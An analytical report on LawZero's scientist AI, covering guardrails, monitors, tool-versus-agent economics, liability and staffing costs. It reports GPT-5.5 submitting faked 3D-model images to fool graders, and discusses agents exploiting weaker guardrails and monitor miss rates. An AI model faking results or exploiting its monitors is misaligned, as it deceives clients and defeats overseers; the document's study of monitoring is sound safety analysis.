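RFdiffusion, a specialized model that generates protein shapes, has a better laboratory record than GPT-6.2. Its developers originally reported that 19% of its designs bound their targets, according to 凤凰网, compared with 10.9% for GPT-6.2, even though GPT-6.2 had help from specialized models. The figures come from separate experiments, so differences in targets or laboratory methods might explain some of the gap.

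GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer-based test in which a model designs a protein around a given fragment. RFdiffusion succeeded 27.8% of the time. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 43.7%, though nobody has yet confirmed that advantage in a laboratory.

The general models are weakest at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, according to oaoage. AlphaFold 2 learned that task in 2021 for about US$34,000 of computing. But GPT-6.2 scored 93% at fitting small molecules into proteins, compared with 50% for the specialized DiffDock-L. OpenAI warns that its models may have memorized parts of some benchmarks, which would inflate their scores in such comparisons.

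Specialized models may not keep their lead over general ones. On a test of ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57. OpenAI published the higher score about five months after it first gave selected organizations access to GPT-5.6. But LawZero can't afford to train a model like GPT-6. The general model it could afford would be much closer to the two open-weight models in the physics test, which solved about half the problems. Specialized models would therefore be worth more to LawZero than to OpenAI.

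OpenAI still saw a use for narrow models in 2025, when it built GPT-4b micro for protein engineering with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes training the model on proteins accompanied by information about their evolution and function. Performance improved predictably with model size, so researchers could experiment cheaply on small versions before the final training run. OpenAI cautions that better scores on computer tests often don't mean a protein model will be more useful in the laboratory.

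### A general model that calls specialized ones

Aguirre suggests combining AI components with ordinary software. No single component would be both highly general and highly capable, but the whole system could be. People could follow how the components work together.

Several research groups have built such systems. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* has a coordinating agent that agrees on the research question with the user and passes the work to specialist agents with their own databases and analysis tools. Another agent reviews the methods and conclusions. In one project, the system used 55,984 clinical trials to study how a drug's progress relates to the cell types where its target occurs. Its conclusions are hypotheses for people to test. Stanford researchers also built Biomni, an AI research assistant for biomedicine. They were responding to a paradox that Moran describes in *AI co-scientist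 performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time*: biomedical tools, papers and data are growing exponentially, yet discovery is getting slower and more expensive.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden upgraded Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery, to study brewer's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. Although the biology of one yeast is a narrow subject, the researchers gave Eve large language models as well as automated reasoning.

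In a scientist AI of this kind, the Predictor would treat a specialized model's output as evidence. Suppose 5% of candidate drugs bind to a certain protein, and a specialized model flags 80% of those that bind and 10% of those that don't. By Bayes's rule, a flagged candidate binds with probability

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

Now suppose the candidate is unlike anything in the specialized model's training data, and the model wrongly flags 40% of such molecules that don't bind. The probability that the candidate binds is then only about 10%. AlphaFold 3 and competing models are less accurate on unfamiliar molecules, so the general part has to detect when a molecule is unfamiliar.

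The physics test suggests that weaker general models struggle with this kind of judgment. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini and GLM both used formulas from the right paper but left them unchanged, even though they hold only in five dimensions. Web search did little for the weaker agents. DeepSeek solved two more problems with it. GLM solved five fewer, mainly because one sign error spread through a linked set of problems. Differences this small could be chance, since each agent took each version of the test only once. The test didn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model.

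Human help could make up for some of this weakness. Chandra and colleagues believe that even the weakest agents in their test would do substantially better if a researcher checked their work and asked for corrections. So a modest general model might be good enough for a scientific instrument. It would need to understand the question, choose a suitable specialized model, judge whether the output applies, and turn that output into a probability. The scientist could catch many of its mistakes.

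As a guardrail, the general part would also have to identify dangers that nobody has mentioned. In the azide example, it could query a specialized chemistry model about reactions with copper, but only if it had already considered the drains. Specialized models can improve the accuracy of its estimates but not its choice of what to estimate. This design would therefore save LawZero much more on a scientific instrument than on a guardrail.

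Combining narrow models can also restore some of the agency that narrowness was supposed to prevent. The Virtual Biotech and Eve, for example, plan their work over several steps. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and having a program carry out the answers.

### LawZero's plans for science

When LawZero announced its Gates Foundation grant in August 2025, it described scientist AI as a way to generate trustworthy hypotheses for scientific research, including drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues had already outlined how scientist AI could propose several theories that fit the existing data, then suggest experiments to distinguish between them. People would run or simulate the experiments, and the results would go into the dataset for the next round.

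The best experiment is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories the most. Its value, called the information gain, is the average of

log₂ [P(outcome | theory, experiment) / P(outcome | experiment)]

over the possible theories and outcomes. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If an experiment would succeed 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other, it yields 0.53 bits on average, where 1 bit would settle the matter. If the chances are 60% and 40%, it yields only 0.03 bits. Unless it were at least 18 times cheaper, the less informative experiment would be the worse purchase.

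Calculating the information gain from every possible experiment would take too long. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have scientist AI invent examples by picking an experiment and a theory and simulating an outcome. One network would learn from these examples to estimate the information gain. Another, a generative flow network, would learn to propose experiments, favoring those with high estimates.

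LawZero could try all of this in one field with small networks, at the low training costs typical of scientific models. But Bengio and colleagues also want a guardrail to reject dangerous or unethical experiments, and the guardrail can't be narrow because it needs broad knowledge. At first, a human scientist could screen the experiments. LawZero could also fine-tune an early guardrail from an existing frontier model, which would give it the broad knowledge but not the safety guarantees.

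## How capable must scientist AI be to replace agents?

To replace agents, scientist AI would have to do paid work almost as well as the best agents, which could complete about two in five freelance jobs in November 2026. The other two roles require less capability. A guardrail has to predict whether an agent's actions would cause harm, but it doesn't have to do the agent's work. A scientific instrument only has to improve on the tools researchers already use.

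Bengio now also plans to build agents out of scientist AI. They could compete with other agents for the same work, but he expects them to need about as much compute.

### What a guardrail has to foresee

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less compute than an agent because it specializes in predicting harm. Rob Wiblin later assumed that a company would want a guardrail as capable as its agent, which would double the compute bill, and Bengio called that roughly right. Perhaps a guardrail that uses less compute would reduce the danger, but a company could safely rely only on one as capable as its agent. Bengio worries that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find and exploit the guardrail's errors.

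The Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance jobs, suggests that a checker can become outdated quickly. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which created the test with the data company Scale AI, tried replacing human graders with AI graders calibrated on the work of older agents. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that when these AI graders assessed newer agents, they overestimated the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold and that of Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. In one job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the deception only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

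Grading work is different from predicting harm, and the AI graders still ranked the agents in roughly the right order. But a guardrail would have the same difficulty whenever the danger is hidden in the details of something an agent has built.

A guardrail can be weaker if it works alongside other monitors. Suppose a company's own monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and scientist AI misses 50%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, which is half as many as the company's monitor misses alone. But if scientist AI misses everything the first monitor misses, it adds nothing. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had decided to have its Mythos model monitor itself because weaker models were worse at it. He thought an independent judge would be valuable even if it were much less intelligent, and Bengio agreed.

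A guardrail also has to recognize harmless actions. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, someone has to deal with 50 interruptions a day. Companies would soon turn such a guardrail off, even if it caught many dangerous actions.

### What a scientific instrument has to improve on

Researchers can already buy very good tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 specialist physics problems for about US$2 each, and LawZero can't afford to train a model that solves such problems better. Scientist AI could still be worth using if its probabilities led to better decisions.

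In the earlier drug example, the candidates that a specialized model flagged would bind to their target about 30% of the time if they resembled its training data, but only about 10% of the time if they didn't. Suppose a laboratory has equal numbers of both kinds and can test 20. If it picks at random, it will find about four that bind. If scientist AI can identify the familiar ones, the laboratory will find about six. The improvement would come entirely from a better estimate of when to trust the specialized model, without any new chemistry. Simpler software that searches for similar molecules might do the same, in which case the laboratory would have little reason to pay for scientist AI.

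Calibrated probabilities can also be useless. If 5% of all candidates bind and the Predictor returns 5% for each, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Wiblin asked whether a Predictor that had learned from verified facts in mathematics and science would work in fields such as psychology. Bengio replied that if it failed, it would do so by giving uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. This kind of failure is safe in a guardrail, but it would lead a scientist to stop using the Predictor.

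Scientists may need help with judgment more than with calculation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Scientist AI could therefore compete with agents on these tasks, but the Predictor would also have little verified data to learn from, so it might do no better.

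### Why agents tend to beat tools

To replace agents fully, scientist AI has to do the work people buy agents for, such as writing software or designing a product. A Predictor that only answered questions would leave people to act on the answers. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could stay in this form, which he called tool AI. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries out the action.

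Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that Branwen began before the release of GPT-3, argues that tools will lose to agents. One reason is that the people who use tools slow them down. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time needed for a job, and the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [h + (1 − h)/s].

However fast the AI gets, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/h, where h is the fraction of the time that the person takes. If the person takes half the time, the work can go at most twice as fast.

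In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O’Shei (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task on a set of benchmarks. Suppose a person needs another 45 minutes to approve and carry out each result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster, at twice the price. If the model spent all its time generating text, this mode would reduce the total from 90 minutes to 63, and removing the person as well would reduce it to 18.

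People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human errors, even a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because being able to choose helps with learning. Researchers who analyze a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. An AI can likewise choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do anything a tool can by just giving an answer instead of acting. The proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large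 any advantage is.

The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies build agents because their users want them. The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models get most of their general knowledge from predicting fixed text, which is how one would train a tool. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at mathematics by practicing, which supports Branwen's argument.

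Scientist AI's design allows some of the choices Branwen lists, such as when to query a database, but it limits reinforcement learning, so Scientist AI would lack the part of agents' advantage that comes from practice in the world.

Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to use them will always exist. In this view, people will choose tools over agents only if the agents are considerably worse.

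### Turning the Predictor into an agent

In 2026, Bengio accepted that people want agents and proposed a safer way to build them. He admitted he could have explained this better in earlier talks, which had focused on systems without goals. A program can query a Predictor for the probability that each of several possible actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm, then carry out the best one.

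In a simple version, the program picks the action a with the highest

Q(goal achieved | x, a),

where x is the situation, and considers only actions for which Q(harm | x, a) is below a threshold. Suppose an online shop's payment page has stopped working. With invented numbers, restarting the server has a 60% chance of fixing the page and a 0.01% chance of serious harm. Rebuilding the customer database has a 90% chance of fixing it and a 2% chance of harm. If the threshold is 0.1%, the program restarts the server. An agent that considered only the goal would rebuild the database.

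*Tools want to become agents* describes a danger in asking any tool for the best plan. The tool may be the most capable resource its owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. In Bengio's design, that plan would have to go through the same harm check as any other.

A job with 500 steps and 20 possible actions at each step would take 20,000 queries to the Predictor, because the program would estimate success and harm separately for each action. A network that had learned to propose good actions would avoid most of these queries. Bengio wants to train such a network, called a policy, and to use the same network as the guardrail. By controlling how both parts learn, he expects to keep the policy away from actions whose harm the guardrail can't estimate reliably.

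The policy would also need practical skill. Wiblin recalled that models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to become competent. Bengio would rely on records of other agents to provide this skill, but it isn't clear that those records would make scientist AI as competent as an agent that had practiced.

Calling scientist AI a non-agentic alternative used to suggest that people would stop using agents and consult a system that only answers questions. In the new plan, only the Predictor at the center is non-agentic, and the finished product is an agent. Branwen's economic argument no longer applies to scientist AI, because no person has to carry out its answers.

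But the product now has to compete with frontier agents. Bengio expects it to need a network and a training run about the same size as theirs, which he said his "little nonprofit" couldn't provide. He also said it might take years rather than months. The guardrail comes first in his plan, partly to allow more time to develop the agent.

The safety case also changes, because Bengio and colleagues prove their result only for the Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can give guarantees for an agent, but the July 2026 paper doesn't contain that proof. LawZero also points out that the Predictor can predict whether an action would violate a moral principle but has no motivation to uphold it. An agent built on the Predictor would therefore behave only as well as its user's goals and its list of prohibited harms allowed.

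Some supporters of the original idea may not want a competitive agent built from scientist AI. Such an agent would be autonomous, general and highly capable, and Aguirre opposes that combination. He could consistently support LawZero's guardrail while rejecting its agent.

### Whether companies would already have tried it

Wiblin objects that companies would already be investing in Bengio's method if it produced more capable AI. This objection is stronger against the agentic version than against a guardrail, because these companies want to sell better agents.

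Bengio blamed competition between the companies. Wiblin added that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to scientist AI would lose ground if the method failed. A company already behind might find the gamble more attractive, because success could put it in the lead. Bengio thought this plausible but preferred that a coalition of governments develop scientist AI, so that no single company or country would control the result.

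Competition could plausibly explain why companies neglect an untested idea. That explanation would be less plausible if LawZero published good results from small models and companies still ignored them, because companies could repeat the experiments at little cost. We should therefore learn more about this objection from LawZero's planned comparisons than from arguing over companies' motives.

### What agents can do now

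METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a system one year behind the frontier would have a horizon of less than three hours. If LawZero trained its own models, its lag would start at 2.3 years under the slower estimate of progress, longer than the horizon took to grow from one hour to 27.

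The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

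Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, written before the November update, reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

The Remote Labor Index tests work that is closer to what customers buy. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects were worth more than US$144,000 in total, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

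When CAIS and Scale AI released the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, when Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An agent only as good as the best one from 13 months earlier would therefore complete about one-sixteenth as many projects as the current leader.

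The models account for only part of this progress. In July CAIS added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the client's instructions and sent the work back until it found no more faults or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to US$150 per project, while the other models had US$50. Scientist AI could use the same kind of software, so LawZero wouldn't have to make up the whole difference by training a better model.

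Even the best agents have a lot of room for improvement. The best score is 41.3% on jobs with a median length of 11.5 hours, although a 27-hour horizon might suggest success on well over half of them. 新智元 reports that longer projects in this test weren't reliably harder for agents, unlike in programming. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

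### Whether buyers need the best model

Many users can do without the most capable model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, although it completes about twice as many freelance jobs. He recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) likewise think many tasks don't justify its price. Their benchmark focuses on the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law.

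DeepSeek's models are far cheaper than Fable 5.2, which O'Shei says costs an average of US$26.54 per benchmark task. O'Shei advises developers to use models like Fable 5.2 only when cheaper ones fail.

These are the opinions of people who test models, and they don't measure what customers buy. Some customers pay for weaker models. DeepSeek earns money from V4.1 Flash, which solved only about half of the physics problems, and Thomson Reuters built its legal product on an open-weight model that was months behind the frontier.

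Customers who use trailing models might not accept a weaker scientist AI. They use trailing models largely because they are cheap, and scientist AI could well cost more to run than an ordinary model of the same size because of its hypotheses and harm checks. It would therefore need some other advantage to attract them.

That advantage could be reliability. Wiblin suggested that banks and armed forces might accept a less capable system if it were less likely to cause a disaster. Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such users, and expects reliability to become a crucial selling point as agents spread. These customers could pay for early development, but the millions of people who use agents for ordinary work would have less reason to switch.

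### When a buyer would choose the weaker system

A simple calculation shows how much safety would have to be worth. Suppose a job is worth V to the buyer, a system completes it with probability p, each attempt costs c, and the buyer expects harm worth h per attempt. The net value of using the system is

pV − c − h.

Leaving harm aside, on a job worth US$1,000, an agent that succeeds 41% of the time and costs US$50 is worth US$360 (US$410 − US$50), while a scientist AI that succeeds 21% of the time and costs US$10 is worth US$200 (US$210 − US$10). The buyer will prefer the scientist AI only if the agent's expected harm exceeds the scientist AI's by more than US$160 per job.

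For an accident that costs US$1 million, this means the agent would have to cause at least one more accident than scientist AI in every 6,250 jobs. For an accident that costs US$10,000, the agent would have to cause at least one more in about every 63 jobs. A buyer who had used the agent for a few dozen jobs without trouble might have no idea whether it exceeded the first rate.

The same formula gives the success rate that scientist AI needs. The table keeps the job at US$1,000 and the costs at US$50 for the agent and US$10 for scientist AI.

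| Extra expected harm from the agent, per job | Success rate at which scientist AI breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| US$50 | 32% |
| US$100 | 27% |
| US$160 | 21% |
| US$300 | 7% |

The success rate that scientist AI needs rises whenever a better agent appears. If the best agent succeeded 60% of the time at the same price, scientist AI would need to succeed 56% of the time to compete without a safety advantage.

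At these success rates and costs, the two systems are equally good for a job worth US$200. For jobs worth less than that, scientist AI is the better choice because it is cheaper, even if the agent is perfectly safe. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth about US$600 each on average. For a job of that value, the agent is the better choice unless it causes over US$80 more harm than scientist AI. If scientist AI also cost US$50 per attempt, that threshold would rise to US$120.

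The calculation so far leaves out the cost of checking whether each attempt succeeded. If checking costs US$200 per attempt, the agent is worth US$160 and scientist AI is worth nothing. The difference is still US$160, but a buyer worried about the agent would now do just as well to hire a person. CAIS's trouble with AI graders suggests that buyers can't easily avoid this cost.

Buyers can also use both systems. If scientist AI tries each US$1,000 job first and the agent attempts only the 79% that fail, the average cost is US$10 + 0.79 × US$50, or US$49.50, slightly less than using the agent every time. Even if scientist AI succeeded only on jobs that the agent could also do, the buyer would lose nothing, as long as checking was cheap. The agent would handle about a fifth fewer jobs, and scientist AI could achieve this partial replacement well before it matched the best agents.

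### How liability, regulation or a pause would change the choice

In this calculation, the buyer counts only the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose the agent causes US$400 more harm per job than scientist AI, but the buyer bears only a quarter of it and strangers bear the rest. The buyer counts US$100, which is less than US$160, and chooses the agent. If the law made the buyer pay for half the harm, it would count US$200 and choose scientist AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that liability could make investments in safety profitable for companies even in the short term.

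Liability works less well for the disasters that worry Bengio most. If each job carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe costing US$1 trillion, the expected harm would be US$1,000 per job. But a company that could pay at most US$10 billion before going bankrupt would count an expected cost of only US$10 per job, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no lawsuits. Liability could therefore persuade companies to prevent ordinary accidents but give them little reason to prevent the largest ones.

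Regulation can apply before any harm occurs. If a rule required human supervision that added US$200 to the cost of each agent job, the agent's value would fall from US$360 to US$160, below scientist AI's US$200. Bengio favors requiring developers to convince independent scientists that their systems are safe. If only scientist AI met that requirement in some field, it would no longer have to beat an agent there. At US$10 per attempt on a US$1,000 job, it would break even with a 1% success rate, or a higher rate once the cost of checking is included.

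Bengio thinks governments hesitate to regulate AI because they fear losing ground to other countries, and that they would find it easier if a safe and competitive system already existed. But scientist AI needs help from regulation most before it is competitive. Rules for particular fields, such as banking, might avoid this problem, because governments could introduce them without restricting the rest of the AI industry.

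A pause in frontier training would stop the target from moving. The best agents would stay on sale, so scientist AI would still need a success rate of about 37% in the example, but its developers would have more time to reach it. LawZero might need 4.2 years to match today's leader, and if training paused, it would then have caught up, provided efficiency kept improving. Progress might slow, though, because followers get many of their methods from the companies that would have stopped training.

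The effect of a pause on scientist AI would depend heavily on its wording. A limit on the size of training runs would allow small guardrails and scientific instruments but block a full-scale agent built from scientist AI. An exemption for safer designs would require inspectors to verify how a developer had trained its model, including whether it had rewarded the model for the consequences of its answers. Bengio has also called for a narrower restriction, asking companies not to design the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust. That would slow frontier development without limiting the size of training runs, so LawZero could keep building towards a full-scale model if it found the money.

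## Can nonprofits and public bodies afford the researchers?

LawZero could pay 100 researchers ordinary Canadian salaries for five years with about a quarter of its C$300 million in Canadian and German funding. If it paid them what the average Anthropic employee earns, the full amount would last about 20 months. LawZero can therefore afford a large research staff, but it can't outbid the leading companies for more than a few people. Those companies pay the most for some of the skills that make training cheap.

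### What the leading companies pay

Anthropic spent US$1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) takes this figure from the company's updated prospectus, which gives an average cost of US$106,920 per employee per month, or about US$1.28 million a year. Dividing the total by the average gives about 5,300 employees, so high pay isn't limited to a few famous researchers. However, the average includes lawyers and salespeople as well as scientists, and a few very large awards could raise it well above what a typical employee gets.

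A pay package at such a company usually combines salary, benefits and stock, and the stock is hard for a nonprofit to match. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach US$1.5 trillion, and it can pay people partly in stock. LawZero has no shares to give, so it must pay in cash.

Meta offered much higher pay in 2025, when it was hiring for a new superintelligence laboratory. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of US$100 million. Altman was describing a competitor's offers, so the figure may be unreliable. One recruit's package was reportedly worth more than US$1 billion, over four times LawZero's total public commitment. According to Kabir, that researcher left in September 2026, after a year. Packages this large normally pay out over several years, so the researcher may have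 received much less than the reported total.

### What LawZero and public bodies offer

LawZero's *ML Research Developer* advertisement is for an engineer with at least three years of industry experience to work on "very large models". It offers health benefits, 20 days of vacation and a 4% retirement contribution, but states no salary. The job board JobLeads lists what looks like the same job at C$90,000 to C$120,000, LawZero's *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)* at C$80,000 to C$120,000, and its *AI Safety Research Lead Montreal* at C$120,000 to C$160,000. These ranges are probably the job board's own estimates, and LawZero may pay more. In an advertisement for a lawyer, LawZero also offered an extra 8% of salary to put towards retirement savings or bonuses.

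LawZero's salary ranges are plausible for Canada. Thomson Reuters advertises a base salary of C$100,000 to C$145,000, plus a possible bonus, for a senior machine learning engineer in Ontario. So a good engineer in Montreal or Toronto who doesn't have an offer from a frontier company would give up little by joining LawZero.

Other nonprofits pay somewhat more. The Institute for Law & AI advertises salaries of US$100,000 to US$175,000 for research scholars, although these scholars study law and have fewer offers from AI companies than machine learning researchers do.

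Governments have to work around their own pay scales. In 2025 Britain's AISI advertised technical research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. This is good pay for the public sector, but even the top of the range is a fraction of Anthropic's average.

Public employers can also be less flexible about how people work. *Research Officer*, an advertisement from Canada's National Research Council for a scientist to develop medical diagnostics in Montreal, offers a two-year contract and requires full-time attendance. An AI researcher with other offers might object to those terms as much as to the salary.

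### A payroll for 100 researchers

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) adds 25% to 40% to base salaries to cover payroll taxes and benefits. The table below adds 30% to a salary of C$110,000 for LawZero, based on the job board's ranges, and to C$190,000 for AISI, roughly the middle of its range. For research staff at AI companies, the table uses the paper's median estimate of US$330,000, which already includes stock and overheads. A Canadian dollar is again taken to be worth 72 US cents.

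| Pay level | Cost per researcher | Cost of 100 for a year | Share of C$300 million, one year | Share, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, from job board ranges | C$143,000 | C$14.3 million | 5% | 24% |
| AISI, middle of its range | C$247,000 | C$24.7 million | 8% | 41% |
| AI companies, 2024 estimate | C$458,000 | C$45.8 million | 15% | 76% |
| Anthropic, average in late 2026 | C$1.78 million | C$178 million | 59% | 297% |

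LawZero could pay its staff at different rates. If it paid 95 people at the rate in the first row and five at Anthropic's average, its payroll would be C$22.5 million a year, less than if it paid the whole team at AISI's rate. It can afford a few expensive specialists as long as their colleagues accept less than a tenth of their pay.

Staff numbers matter as much as pay. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 employees in July 2026. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, could see it growing to 100 within a year and to well over 300 later. In February, The Logic had reported a target of more than 200. At the first rate in the table, 300 people would cost C$43 million a year, or C$214 million over five years. At AISI's rate, they would use up the whole commitment in about four years. Not all of these employees would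 be researchers, and LawZero would hire them gradually, but a plan for 300 people leaves little money for compute or the Berlin office unless LawZero finds other funding.

### The staff share of development cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated what it cost to develop four large models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted the computing for experiments as well as the final run, and estimated staff costs from the list of contributors to each model:

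staff cost = contributors × fraction of full-time work × annual pay × years.

OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4. If each spent 20% of their time on it, the median share in the study, they did the work of about 57 full-time employees. At US$330,000 per employee per year, they would cost about US$19 million for each year of development.

Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models, or 19% to 33% excluding stock compensation. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from US$4 million to US$90 million, but the staff share changed little because the number of contributors also rose, from 25 to 284. Cottier and colleagues consider the 49% for Gemini Ultra unusually high. Google makes its own chips, which reduces its hardware costs, and the study may have overestimated the work involved because Google listed 941 contributors.

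Anthropic's accounts suggest that compensation's share of spending has since fallen. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly US$10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Employee compensation was about 15% of the total for compute, infrastructure and compensation. But the compute figure includes the cost of serving customers, and the compensation figure includes people who don't develop models.

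Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third of the US$8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year. As a rough correction, if two-thirds of third-quarter compute spending and between half and all of compensation went to research and development, staff made up between 11% and 20% of development cost. Pay per person has risen a great deal since the period Cottier and colleagues studied, but compute spending has grown much faster. Anthropic spent US$433 million on compute in all of 2023, about a ninetieth of its current annual rate.

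LawZero's split between pay and compute would be closer to that of the companies a few years ago. If it spread C$300 million evenly over five years, it would have C$60 million a year, and 100 researchers would take 24% of that at the job board's rates or 41% at AISI's. Doubling pay would therefore force LawZero to make a noticeable cut in compute, while Anthropic could double everyone's pay for less than a fifth of what it spends on compute.

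### How far a mission makes up for lower pay

Some people will accept less money to work on something they believe in. A researcher who could earn w dollars a year at a company, and who values LawZero's mission and freedom at m dollars a year, will join if LawZero pays at least w − m. For someone whose alternative is a senior job at Thomson Reuters, m can be small or even zero. Someone who could earn Anthropic's average pay would have to value the mission and freedom at more than C$1.6 million a year to accept C$110,000.

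LawZero's mission should help it most in recruiting talented people who don't yet have an offer from a frontier company, such as new graduates. LawZero is well placed to find them because it grew out of Mila, Montreal's academic AI institute, and has its office in Mila's building. It also offers them the chance to work on Bengio's ideas. Its growth from 15 employees at its launch to about 40 a year later shows that it can recruit, but not how many of its first choices turned it down.

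OpenAI's early years show that a nonprofit's mission can attract top researchers for less than they could earn elsewhere, but that their pay can still take up much of a small nonprofit's budget. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and had 52 employees in 2016. Its tax filing for that year shows spending of about US$11 million, including more than US$7 million on pay and benefits. Ilya Sutskever, its leading researcher, received more than US$1.9 million, about a quarter of the staff bill. He later told The New York Times that he had turned down offers worth several times as much.

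OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, which let it raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and for attracting and keeping talented people. Even with a famous mission and wealthy donors, it decided that it needed something like stock. Compute was probably the larger reason for the change, so this doesn't prove that a nonprofit can't keep its researchers.

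High pay doesn't guarantee that a researcher will stay, as Meta's billion-dollar recruit showed. A public share sale at Anthropic could help LawZero a little, because employees who become rich from their stock can afford to work for less, and some of them may prefer a safety nonprofit to another few years at a company.

### Whether a small team is enough

LawZero doesn't need hundreds of people if a few good ones can build a strong model. For example, GPT-3 is credited to 25 people, and Thomson Reuters needed at most three dozen engineers and scientists for its legal model.

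Contributor lists are a poor guide to team size. Google listed 428 of Gemini's 941 contributors simply as "contributor", and Cottier and colleagues assumed that each typically did about 1% of a full-time job. Together they would amount to only about four full-time workers. A short list can understate the size of a team if it omits the people who built the computing cluster or collected the data. The Thomson team also started from Alibaba's finished model, so Alibaba's engineers had already done much of the work.

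A safety laboratory also needs people that a company following a known recipe could do without. LawZero's *Director, Evaluations* describes a team of 8 to 10 people, separate from its main research and product teams, who would test its claims about scientist AI. They would design new benchmarks and try to trick the guardrail into approving harmful requests. At the job board's rates, ten such people would cost only C$1.4 million a year. Hiring the director may be harder because the leading companies need the same people. LawZero wants at least ten years of experience in machine learning, five of them in leadership, and practical knowledge of testing frontier models.

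A small team can be affordable but still hard to recruit. With only 30 researchers, LawZero would depend more on each one, and losing two or three to a company could set it back by months.

### AI assistance as a research expense

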